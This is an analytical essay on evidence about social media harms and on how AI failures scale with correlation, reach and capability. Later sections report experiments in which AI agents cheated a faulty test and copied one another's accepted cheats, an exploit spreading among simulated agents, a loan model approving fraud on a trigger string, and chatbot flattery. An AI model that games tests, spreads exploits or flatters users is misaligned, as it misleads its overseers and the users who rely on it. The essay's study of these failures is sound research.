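Haidt and Rausch discuss four analyses of experiments in which people gave up or reduced social media. Ferguson, Burnell and Lemahieu each led a new analysis, and Thrul and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's data. Positive numbers mean people felt better after cutting down.

| Analysis | Experiments | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27, of mixed length and outcome | 0.088 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.197) |
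| Thrul | Ferguson's, split by length | −0.175 under a week, 0.156 over a week |
| Burnell | 32, with 5,544 participants | 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety, 0.22 for wellbeing |
| Lemahieu | Mostly a week or less | No significant effect on mood or life satisfaction |

Haidt and Rausch attribute the pattern to withdrawal. People feel irritable for a few days after giving up a habit and then improve, so mixing short and long experiments cancels out a real benefit. This is plausible and would account for Lemahieu's result as well as Ferguson's. It would be more convincing if a large new trial measured wellbeing every few days and found the predicted dip and recovery.

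The 2025 trial's effects on depression were only about a fifth (Facebook) and a seventh (Instagram) of Burnell's average. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the trial lasted longer than any previous one. It also had more than six times as many participants as Burnell's 32 experiments combined. Those small experiments may exaggerate the benefit, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results and because participants who know they are cutting down may expect to feel better. Or the effects may really have been larger, because some of the experiments restricted several platforms at once and left people fewer others to switch to.

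Meta ran its own test with the research company Nielsen in 2020, and people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta dismissed the findings as tainted by media coverage of the company and stopped the work. The findings became public through a lawsuit in 2025. Participants' expectations may have influenced the results, but they may also have influenced nearly every experiment of this kind, including those that found no effect.

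### Is the effect the same for everyone?

Braghieri and colleagues found the largest effects among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits made mental illness more likely. Those students also became more likely to be diagnosed with depression and to take antidepressants. In the 2020 deactivation trial, people who felt worse at the start benefited more.

The larger trial did not confirm that pattern. The benefits of leaving Facebook or Instagram did not differ significantly between heavier and lighter users, or between people who started out more and less happy. On Facebook, people over 35 seemed to benefit most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the harm falls mainly on teenagers.

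The Instagram results fit it better. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while every other group improved by less than half as much. If 10% of these women had been past a threshold for poor mental health, leaving Instagram would have lowered the share to about 8.2%, or 18,000 fewer women per million. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and when researchers divide participants in many ways, some groups stand out by chance.

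Trials of adults cannot show how social media affects a 12-year-old. Haidt and Rausch think puberty is an especially sensitive period, and cite a study in which the link between heavy use and poor mental health was strongest at 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. If they are right, experiments on students and adults will understate the harm. But this evidence is correlational, and the same pattern could arise if unhappy children of those ages are especially drawn to their phones.

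### What happens when everyone leaves together

A person who quits Instagram while their friends stay may lose touch with them. Suppose a platform lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.15 standard deviations, but someone who quits while others stay loses 0.10 from missing out. A deactivation trial would find a benefit of 0.05, a third of what people would gain if they all quit. A trial could also overstate the gain from everyone quitting, if people who quit still get news and invitations from friends who stay.

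Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure this problem in 2023. On average, American college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. The Happier Lives Institute notes that nobody has yet replicated the study, and what people say they would pay does not measure their mental health.

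Rose had described a more general form of the problem. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, comparing individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if social media has made all teenagers meet in person less often, those without accounts will also be lonelier, so comparing them with heavy users will miss that part of the harm.

Haidt and Rausch believe such group effects could be much larger than the effects on individuals. The college study offers a partial test, because it measured what happened when Facebook reached a whole campus, including the roughly 15% of students who didn't join. The effect of Facebook's arrival on severe depression was 0.07 standard deviations, close to the 0.09 in the 2020 trial of individuals. Braghieri and colleagues say this is consistent with most of the effect coming from people's own use, but warn against relying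 on the comparison because the studies differ in many ways. Facebook in 2005 also replaced much less time with friends than smartphones do.

Other researchers have studied how mental health changed when fast internet arrived. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, it got worse in the areas that received fast internet, especially among young people. One American study of the years 2000 to 2008 found that it improved, apparently because broadband helped local economies. These studies measure the effect of everything people do with a fast connection, so they can't isolate the effect of social media.

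International comparisons are harder for Haidt and Rausch to explain. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) report in *Executive summary* that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago. Elsewhere, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common. This makes it hard to attribute the Western decline to social media alone. Social media could still be harmful, since other improvements may have offset the harm elsewhere or the effect may depend on local culture.

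### How large is large enough?

Haidt and Rausch use a threshold calculation to argue that the effects are not small. They take a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people score that low. Raising everyone's score by Burnell's 0.22 standard deviations would lower the share to 5.0%, about a third less.

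The result depends heavily on which experiments one believes. With the effect of 0.060 from the large Facebook trial, the share falls only to 6.8%, a reduction of about a ninth. Among the 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who Haidt and Rausch assume use social media, that would mean roughly 320,000 fewer cases, compared with roughly 1 million under the earlier estimate. Both numbers assume that adolescents would respond as the mostly older participants did, and that the benefit would be the same for everyone.

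Still, 320,000 adolescents would be a lot, and comparisons with other effects suggest that small average effects can matter. The Happier Lives Institute points out that the harm from Facebook's arrival at colleges was about as large as the benefit it had found from giving cash to people in extreme poverty. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by about 22% as much, with no drawback except whatever people missed about it.

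The same effect can look minor when compared with a larger one. In the World Happiness Report (2026), girls in the UK and Ireland gained four times as much life satisfaction from moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school as from moving from high to low social media use. Across 47 countries, the gain was six times as large. These are correlations, and an age limit on social media may be much easier to introduce than a sense of belonging is to build. A government deciding what to do would need to know the cost of each improvement as well as its size.

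Haidt and Rausch also count direct harms, such as sexual harassment and blackmail, which can occur without any change in average wellbeing. An internal Instagram survey found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to all 39 million American users aged 10 to 19 and estimate that 5.7 million are affected each week, although 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million. More importantly, the rate came from one platform and a narrow age group. Applying it only to 13- to 15-year-olds, and assuming they all use Instagram, gives about 1.5 million a week.

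That is still a very large number, and establishing that a message was sent on Instagram does not require a randomized trial. Haidt and Rausch also estimate that direct harms affect more than ten million Americans a year. This total is much less certain, because the same adolescent may suffer several kinds of harm and some harassment would have happened at school or by text message anyway.

### Age limits and phone bans

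Australia raised the minimum age for a social media account to 16 in 2025. A national limit can provide evidence that deactivation trials can't, because it removes a teenager's friends from the platforms as well. The most useful comparison would be between adolescents in Australia and those in similar countries without a limit, before and after the change. Comparing Australians just under 16 with those just over would miss some of the effect of friends leaving, since the older ones also lose contact with younger friends on the platforms.

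Researchers will also need to measure how much use falls. If many children keep their accounts or move to other apps, wellbeing might hardly change even if social media does serious harm.

School phone bans are a weaker test, because a pupil who can't use a phone during lessons can still spend five hours on TikTok in the evening. Haidt and Rausch say that these bans are beginning to produce educational benefits, citing a 2025 study by Sungu and colleagues on academic performance and a Dutch study that found better focus. Improvements in marks and focus are not evidence of less depression.

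### The 2026 verdicts

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after another verdict in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. The jury held the companies liable for harming her health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts at $6 million. Meta has appealed, as the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July.

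The Los Angeles jury had to decide what happened to one plaintiff, and its verdict doesn't show how many other people the platforms harmed or helped. Even if the average effect on all users were zero, she could have suffered the injury she described. A large average effect wouldn't prove her case either, because she might have become ill for other reasons.

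## Allowing for failures that strike many users together

Most of the totals so far are averages, and a harm that averages 1,000 cases a day may occur at a steady rate or in occasional large bursts. Bursts are more likely when failures are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because users share the same model, update or data. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is the sum of each user's chance of one, but it makes days with very large numbers of failures far more likely.

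### How correlation widens the range

Suppose N people use a chatbot on a given day, and each has a probability p of encountering a failure. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two users' failures. It is 0 if one user's failure reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if either everyone has a failure or nobody does. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

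Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance if failures are independent. The bracketed factor adjusts it for pairs of users whose failures tend to coincide.

With a million users and p = 0.001, the expected number is 1,000 failures a day. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so almost every day has between 900 and 1,100 failures. If the correlation ρ between any two users' failures is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160. This small correlation has a large effect because a million users form about 500 billion pairs, and each pair adds to the variance. Even a correlation of one in a million would double the variance compared with independent failures.

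Adding users makes the total number of failures more predictable if failures are independent, but hardly does so if they are correlated. Going from a million users to a billion cuts the standard deviation from about 3% of the expected number of failures to about 0.1% if failures are independent. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation stays at more than three times the expected number.

When the standard deviation is that large, the daily counts can't follow a bell curve, because they can't fall below zero. Very different patterns can also have the same average and the same ρ:

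| Pattern | Most days | Bad days | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (ρ = 0) | About 1,000 | None | – |
| Frequent shared faults (ρ = 0.01) | 0 | 11,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Rare shared faults (ρ = 0.01) | 900 | 101,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A developer can estimate ρ from how much its daily counts vary, but only if the records include some bad days. In the last pattern, there is a 69% chance that a year has none. In such a year, the developer would see about 900 failures a day and no sign of correlation. It is safer to estimate shared faults separately, by multiplying the chance of each one by the number of failures it would cause, and to report the bad case alongside the average.

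Correlation can also increase expected harm. Suppose every failure leads someone to call a poison helpline that can answer 2,000 calls a day. If failures are independent, the helpline answers everyone. In the second pattern, the average number of calls is the same, but 9,000 of the 11,000 callers on a bad day get no answer.

### Why separate systems fail together

The simplest cause of correlated failures is a single update sent to everyone, as with GPT-4o in April 2025. But systems run by different organisations can also fail together if they use the same model or were trained on the same data.

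In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. They show that algorithmic monoculture can do damage even without a comparable shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the second firm to hire must take the next name on a list with the same mistakes, whereas its own staff would have ranked the candidates independently. The two hires can therefore be worse on average than if both firms had relied on their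 staff. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would avoid this problem.

Similar systems may keep rejecting the same applicant. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether shared components make this more likely. They trained models on census and credit records to predict such things as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records. Checking accuracy alone would have missed this difference, because the two groups' error rates were almost identical.

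The results for shared base models were mixed. Image classifiers built on one large model were less likely to fail the same people than classifiers trained from scratch, possibly because the large model was trained on much broader data.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for repeated rejection in 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, had screened all the applications using online games. Among people who applied for four positions, its software rejected 10% from all four. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 42% for each position, the figure would have been about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. That is also far more than chance would predict, but it is only about 21 people.

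Repeated rejection doesn't prove that the software was wrong, because some applicants may suit few of the jobs they apply for. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US firms, where repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But the fictitious applicants were meant to be equally appealing, so employers had less reason to agree about them. The researchers also ran 939 real applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so the software didn't shut anyone out of every job, though it made some people's searches much longer.

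### How often language models make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which may limit how much spreading users among different companies' chatbots makes failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

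Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Competition between leading developers may therefore provide less variety than you would expect from the number of brands.

Random guessing is a low standard, because people also find some wrong options more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

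Asking more models helps little when they often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures this loss with the bracket from the variance formula. Its nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. By the same calculation, a million users with ρ = 0.01 are equivalent to only about 100 independent users. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People also disagree on many of the questions, so the rate may be lower for clearer ones.

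Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations implied a rate of only 2.3%. The observed rate is based on just 17 problems, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is still above 2.3%.

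Shared errors also weaken safeguards in which one model checks another. If two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using detectors that read the models' internal activity. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent, 3.3% when the correlation is 0.26, and 4.2% when it is 0.36. In the paper's data, pairing different families cut the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of detector the share rose slightly.

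The failure rates that go into an estimate can also be too low if an AI grader has the same blind spot as the chatbot it grades, because the failures the grader misses are never counted.

None of these correlations can serve as ρ in the formula for users, because they describe models answering identical questions, and users ask different questions at different times. Even if two models both misunderstand the same drug interaction, the number of people harmed today depends on how many ask about it today.

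### Failures that spread between agents

AI agents that work together can copy one another's failures. This raises the expected number of failures as well as the variance. If each failure leads to an average of m more, and m is below 1, one original failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − m) failures, including itself. That is 2 if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, failures can keep multiplying until somebody intervenes or no agents are left to affect.

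*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to cheat by writing code just to pass that test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat.

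Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

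Some of the gap between 44% and 2% could have arisen without copying, if certain problems made both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. But a direct change to the shared record gave strong evidence of copying. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to it, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents rose from 17% to 58%.

Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading, because other agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

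The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. About 80% of the agents used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results therefore can't show how often such outbreaks would begin in ordinary use.

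Failures that strike many users together can begin on their own. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system. The exploit spread through a shared library and later through messages, although some agents objected.

It is still unclear how strongly bad behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents apparently picked up exploits from a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have had less influence than the number of cheats suggests.

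### When sharing a system reduces harm

A shared fault is easier to notice than many scattered ones, and one repair can remove it everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find and correct if every decision depends on one algorithm. The paper still treats the loss of independent opinions as a real cost.

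They are less worried about exclusion, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whether firms use one algorithm or many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. That reassurance doesn't extend to medical advice, because a chatbot giving one person a dangerous answer doesn't result in anyone else getting a safe one.

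The pymetrics data partly support the argument about detection. Because one company had screened applicants for 156 employers, researchers could examine the results for all those employers together. They found that in about 11% of positions, Black applicants faced a disadvantage large enough to meet a US standard for investigating discrimination. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had pooled all the positions and found no such disadvantage, so having the data in one place helped only once the results were separated by position.

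Whether sharing one chatbot reduces total harm depends largely on how developers find faults. Suppose a million people use either one chatbot or ten unrelated ones with 100,000 users each. Each chatbot has the same chance of developing a fault, which then affects 1 in 1,000 of its users a day. One failure in 100 leads to a complaint.

| When the developer repairs the fault | Failures if the single chatbot is faulty | Failures if all ten chatbots are faulty |
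|---|---|---|
| After 100 complaints | 10,000 in 10 days | 100,000 in 100 days |
| After 30 days, regardless of complaints | 30,000 | 30,000 |

If complaints lead to the repair, sharing one chatbot instead of using ten unrelated ones cuts the expected number of failures by a factor of ten, because complaints accumulate ten times as fast. If the repair takes 30 days regardless, perhaps because a wrong drug dose does its damage slowly, the expected number is the same. But the bad case is then much worse with a single chatbot, because ten unrelated chatbots will rarely all be faulty at once. If each has a 10% chance of a fault, the chance that all ten have one is 1 in 10 billion.

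Some faults produce few complaints because users like them, as with the milder flattery in ChatGPT before the April 2025 update. Having several systems helps in such cases, because researchers can compare their users. If all chatbot users have the same chatbot, researchers can compare them only with people who don't use one, and those people may differ in many other ways.

A single repair fixes every copy of a model only if the developer controls them all. A company can replace the model behind its own chatbot overnight, but people who have downloaded a model may keep running the faulty version for years. Agents may also keep copying a fault after someone has corrected the record. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

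## Judging whether reach or capability sets the scale of harm

How quickly a developer repairs a fault is one of three limits on the harm the fault can do. Capability limits how bad a single outcome can be, and reach limits how many outcomes there are. When defenders of iterative deployment argue that early systems can do only limited damage, they rely mainly on low capability and partly on quick repair. Multiplying the three limits gives the most harm a fault could do:

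maximum harm = worst single outcome × harmful outcomes per day × days until repair

Suppose a weak system can cost a user $20 at most. If 200 million people use it each day and 1 in 1,000 of them loses that much, a fault that lasts 30 days costs $120 million. A far more capable system could cost a user $1 million, but only 10,000 people use it each day and 1 in 100,000 of them suffers that loss. Over the same 30 days, it costs $3 million on average. The largest loss to one user is 50,000 times as large with the capable system, but the total is a fortieth as large. A system that can do only limited damage with each mistake can therefore still cause great harm in total.

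Low capability limits harm less than it appears to, even for a single mistake. A chatbot that can only write text can still persuade people to empty their bank accounts, though it can't take the money itself. The worst outcome then depends on what the reader can do. The families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o allege that its replies contributed to deaths.

Quick repair partly offsets the harm from growing reach, because complaints about a fault accumulate faster when there are more users. Suppose a fault hurts 1 in 100,000 users a day and 1 in 100 of those people complains. The developer acts after 100 complaints and then needs a day to withdraw the faulty version. With 500 million daily users, the complaints take two days to arrive, and the fault hurts 15,000 people in three days. With a billion daily users, they take one day, and the fault hurts 20,000 people in two days. Doubling the reach raises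 the total by only a third in this example, but it would double the total if nobody complained.

### What a weak system cannot do

*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) describes how GPT-2 did no harm because it was too weak to hurt anyone. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, represented Google at a 2019 dinner where OpenAI and outside researchers discussed the model's risks. He meant to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons, and that the people who worried about its successors had a point.

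GPT-2 also had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so its record alone can't show whether low capability or low reach limited its harm. But more users would probably not have led to much more harm. So much of what GPT-2 wrote made no sense that hardly anyone would have followed its medical advice.

The case that capability sets the scale of harm is strongest for catastrophic acts. Carlini orders the dangers of AI by how capable models would have to be to cause them. Large-scale fraud needs models little better than those of early 2025, while mass unemployment needs much better ones. Helping one person make a biological weapon would take a model with more knowledge and skill than any individual has today. A model that can't give that help in any conversation adds nothing to this harm, however many people use it.

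Once a model can give such help, reach matters again. If 1 user in 100 million would try to misuse it, a model with 10,000 users will probably have no such user, while a model with 1.2 billion users will have about 12. This kind of harm requires both capability and reach, so a developer can prevent it by withholding either.

Capability can also create reach by making an activity cheap. Carlini's example is spear phishing, in which a criminal researches a victim and writes them a tailored message. This takes a person hours or days, so each attempt costs hundreds of dollars. Suppose an attempt costs $200 and 1 in 100 succeeds. The criminal then needs an average of $20,000 per success to break even, which rules out most victims. If a language model does the same work for 20 cents, $20 is enough, and almost everyone becomes worth attacking. The model has to write as convincingly as a competent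 fraudster, but most of the added harm comes from the number of attempts.

### What a mediocre system can do at scale

The opposite case rests on what Marcus called "Mediocre AI", and Carlini himself makes a version of it. He expects companies to give AI jobs that it does badly, because it is cheap and doesn't get tired. An employee who can't do a job will usually say so and then learn, but Carlini argues that a model will carry on and fail without alerting anyone.

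He finds it plausible that AI could do "a billion dollars of harm dispersed across a few hundred million people", but he doesn't expect single mistakes to cost billions, since companies will guard against those. A billion dollars spread across 300 million people is about $3.30 each. Someone who loses $3.30 through a billing error may never notice, and is unlikely to complain if they do. A low limit on the harm to each person can therefore increase the total, because the fault takes longer to get fixed.

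Criminals can also turn a weakness that causes little harm by accident into a very expensive one. Carlini imagines a bank whose language model reviews business loan applications and approves fraudulent ones if they contain a certain string of odd characters. If people used the string to get 1,000 loans of $2 million each, the bank would be exposed to $2 billion of fraud. Tests on ordinary applications would miss the weakness, because honest applicants would never type those characters. A bank with a thousand human loan officers would be less exposed, because the same trick would be unlikely to work on all of them.

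The evidence favours reach as the main influence on total harm when a weak system can already cause the harm, but capability matters more for harms that require a much stronger system.

### How slowly AI enters dangerous work

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's risks come mainly from its use, but expect its use in high-stakes work to grow slowly. They distinguish availability from use, because a company can release a product to everyone in a day but people need much longer to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station for electricity to show up in productivity statistics, because factories had to reorganise around it.

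They also describe a gap between capability and reliability. Driverless cars improved by learning from their own driving, much as game-playing programs learn from their own games. The programs took hours, but the cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let unreliable cars practise on public roads. If other dangerous jobs follow this pattern, AI will be fairly reliable before it is widely used in them.

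Polling published since the essay appeared weakens its point about infrequent use. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman, 2026) reports polling by Ipsos and the research group Epoch AI, which found that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. However, the poll doesn't show that hospitals or banks have handed dangerous decisions to AI.

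A bigger difficulty is that individuals don't wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may spend years testing an AI system before it lets doctors rely on it, while a patient can ask a chatbot about a drug tonight without any involvement from the regulator that approves medical devices. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect limited harm from AI inside hospitals, but a much weaker one when people get medical advice from chatbots at home.

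### Whether it is better to fail early

If failures become more damaging as systems gain power, it seems better to have them early. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk would not prevent the fall, but it would let her climb higher first, so giving it to her would do harm. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail and its power keeps growing, a safety measure that only postpones the first failure makes that failure worse.

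The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and consider several replies. Optimists think safety can improve faster than danger grows, so the disaster may never happen. Others would limit the damage if it does. A third group considers what would happen after the first failure, such as what people would learn from it.

Iterative deployment depends on developers learning enough from small failures to prevent large ones. The climbing example gives some reason to doubt this. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a climber might learn little from a minor fall, whereas a broken ankle would force her to change her approach. The GPT-4o episode is a little like this. OpenAI left a milder version with a similar fault in place for weeks, but acted within days when users mocked the extreme version.

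Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. By that definition, a chatbot whose advice killed 10,000 people one at a time would not count as having failed. Their argument is therefore about the worst single event, and it can't show that less powerful systems do less harm in total, because it leaves out how many people use them.

### ChatGPT's growth from 500 million to 1.2 billion users

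High reach would be less worrying if reach grew only after systems had become safe. ChatGPT's user numbers give an idea of how fast reach has grown. The figures below come from OpenAI (via Samaa TV and The Keyword), The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
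| March 2025 | 500 million | – |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 40% |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 14% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 13% |
| July 2026 | About 1 billion | 11% |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 20% |

The number of users rose by a factor of 2.4 over this period. OpenAI still gave a figure of about 1.2 billion in November and early December.

One person can be counted as more than one weekly user. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains that in a 2025 study OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie. Someone who has two accounts, or who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in, could count twice. Nobody outside the company knows how many duplicates there are, or whether a change in counting explains some of the growth in users. Duplicates inflate harm estimates based on a rate per user, but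 not those based on a count of messages.

The number of users can also understate the growth in use. ChatGPT users sent more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, or about 30 a week for each of the 700 million users. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 5.1 billion a day. The true number is probably higher, because people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI also found that its users were becoming more diverse and widely spread around the world, so a failure rate measured on the users of 2025 may not apply to later users.

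### Why reach grows

The timing of ChatGPT's growth only loosely fits the obvious explanation that better models attract more users by giving better answers. The number of users rose by 60% in the seven months to October 2025 and by only 25% in the next nine, although OpenAI kept releasing better models. ChatGPT reached a billion users seven months later than OpenAI had hoped. Competition was one reason for the delay, according to BNN Bloomberg, but people who moved to another chatbot still add to AI's total reach.

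Falling costs provide a more specific link between capability and reach. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a small model called GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

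The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline slows to about 5-fold a year. An ability that only a few customers can afford may therefore become cheap enough to offer to everybody within a year or two. At the average rate, an answer that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two.

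Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs. One reader, Nils Lehr, also objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' money accounts for part of the fall in prices. That is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of technical progress, but it matters less for reach, because low prices attract users even when they are subsidised.

When costs fall, the number of users doesn't grow in proportion. Between October 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT's users increased by half, while the cost of a given level of performance probably fell more than tenfold. The number of potential users is limited, and companies can also spend the savings on longer answers or on agents that work for hours.

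Price and placement affect reach independently of how good the models are. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from December 2026, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 1.2 billion and its paying users at just over 100 million, so about 11 in 12 pay nothing. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans, which gives it a reason to keep serving people who will never subscribe. The reach of Google's AI Overviews depends even less on users' choices, because they appear above search results whether or not anyone asked for them. If Google decided to show them on twice as many searches, their reach would immediately double with no change in the model.

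### Cheap models with many users, strong models with few

At any one time, the most capable systems often have the least reach. BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that many businesses and developers were turning to less sophisticated models to save money. OpenAI launched Luna, a weaker model, at a fifth of the price of Sol, its strongest GPT-5.6 model, and cut Luna's price by 80% within weeks. If Sol's price stayed the same, a customer could then buy 25 times as much use of Luna as of Sol for the same money.

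OpenAI introduced an always-on personal agent in September 2026 but at first offered it only to subscribers on two of its more expensive plans, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch. About a twelfth of ChatGPT's users pay anything, so the agent must have started with a much smaller share than that. Social media ranking algorithms are an older, opposite example, since billions of people see what they select even though Russell thinks they are unintelligent.

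These examples are consistent with the longer trend. The same article describes a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that comes close to the more powerful GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. A strong model starts with few users, and a model about as good reaches many more people once it is cheap. That delay supports the limited-damage argument if developers use it to find faults while few people are exposed, but much less so if the cheap version is a different model with faults of its own.

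### How much better the models have to get

When reach grows, the failure rate has to fall to keep total harm constant. If reach grows 1.5-fold, as ChatGPT's did between October 2025 and September 2026, the rate has to fall by a third. A 65% fall, the low end of the improvements OpenAI reported for sensitive conversations, would nearly halve the total despite that growth. The table shows the effect of changing the harm per failure as well.

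| Reach | Failure rate | Harm per failure | New total, if the old total was 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by half | Unchanged | Unchanged | 150 |
| Up by half | Down by a third | Unchanged | 100 |
| Up by half | Down by 65% | Unchanged | 53 |
| Up by half | Down by 65% | Doubled | 105 |
| Up by half | Down by 65% | Ten times as high | 525 |

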